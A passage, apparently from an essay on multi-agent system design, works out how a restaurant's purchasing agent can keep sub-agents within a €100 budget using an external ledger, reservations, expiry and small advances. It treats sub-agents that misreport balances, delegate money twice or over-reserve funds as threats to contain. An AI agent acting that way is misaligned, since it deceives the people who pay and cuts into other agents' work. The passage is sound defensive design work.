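The total can't exceed €100 as long as no money can leave without a reservation, even if the sub-agents have the wrong balance. A ledger that only records what agents report is another set of self-reports, so the restaurant, which pays, should keep the ledger itself or have its payment provider keep it. The provider should reject any charge that doesn't match a reservation for that agent and amount. This would also catch an agent that delegates the same money twice in separate delegation tokens.

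The ledger can record actual payments directly, but it has to rely on the AI service for the final token count, which is hard to verify when the reasoning is hidden. A reservation still helps, because the agent can set the request's token limit to match it. The service can then overstate its use only up to that limit.

Reservations make another false claim possible, because a sub-agent can overstate how much it needs. If it reserves €100 and needs only €5, it hasn't overspent, but it has stopped the other two from spending. The ledger can't verify how much an agent needs, but it can limit the size of each reservation and let unused ones expire, which bounds the harm from both excessive reservations and crashes. A payment may still be in transit when its reservation expires, and if the ledger frees the money at once, another agent can spend it before that payment arrives. The ledger should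 therefore free the money only when the earlier payment can no longer go through.

If every purchase needs the ledger's approval, an attacker can also stop all the restaurant's buying by flooding the ledger with requests. The buying agent could avoid that dependence by giving each sub-agent a third of the budget at the start. As long as the payment provider enforces the three limits, this prevents overspending without any further messages. But a fish agent with €33 can't buy €50 worth of fish, even if the wine agent never uses its share.

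Small advances are a reasonable compromise. The ledger could release €10 at a time to each sub-agent and deduct it from the free balance immediately. During an outage, each sub-agent could still spend what it held, and total spending would stay within €100. Larger advances would keep the sub-agents working through a longer outage, but would leave more money idle with agents that don't need it.
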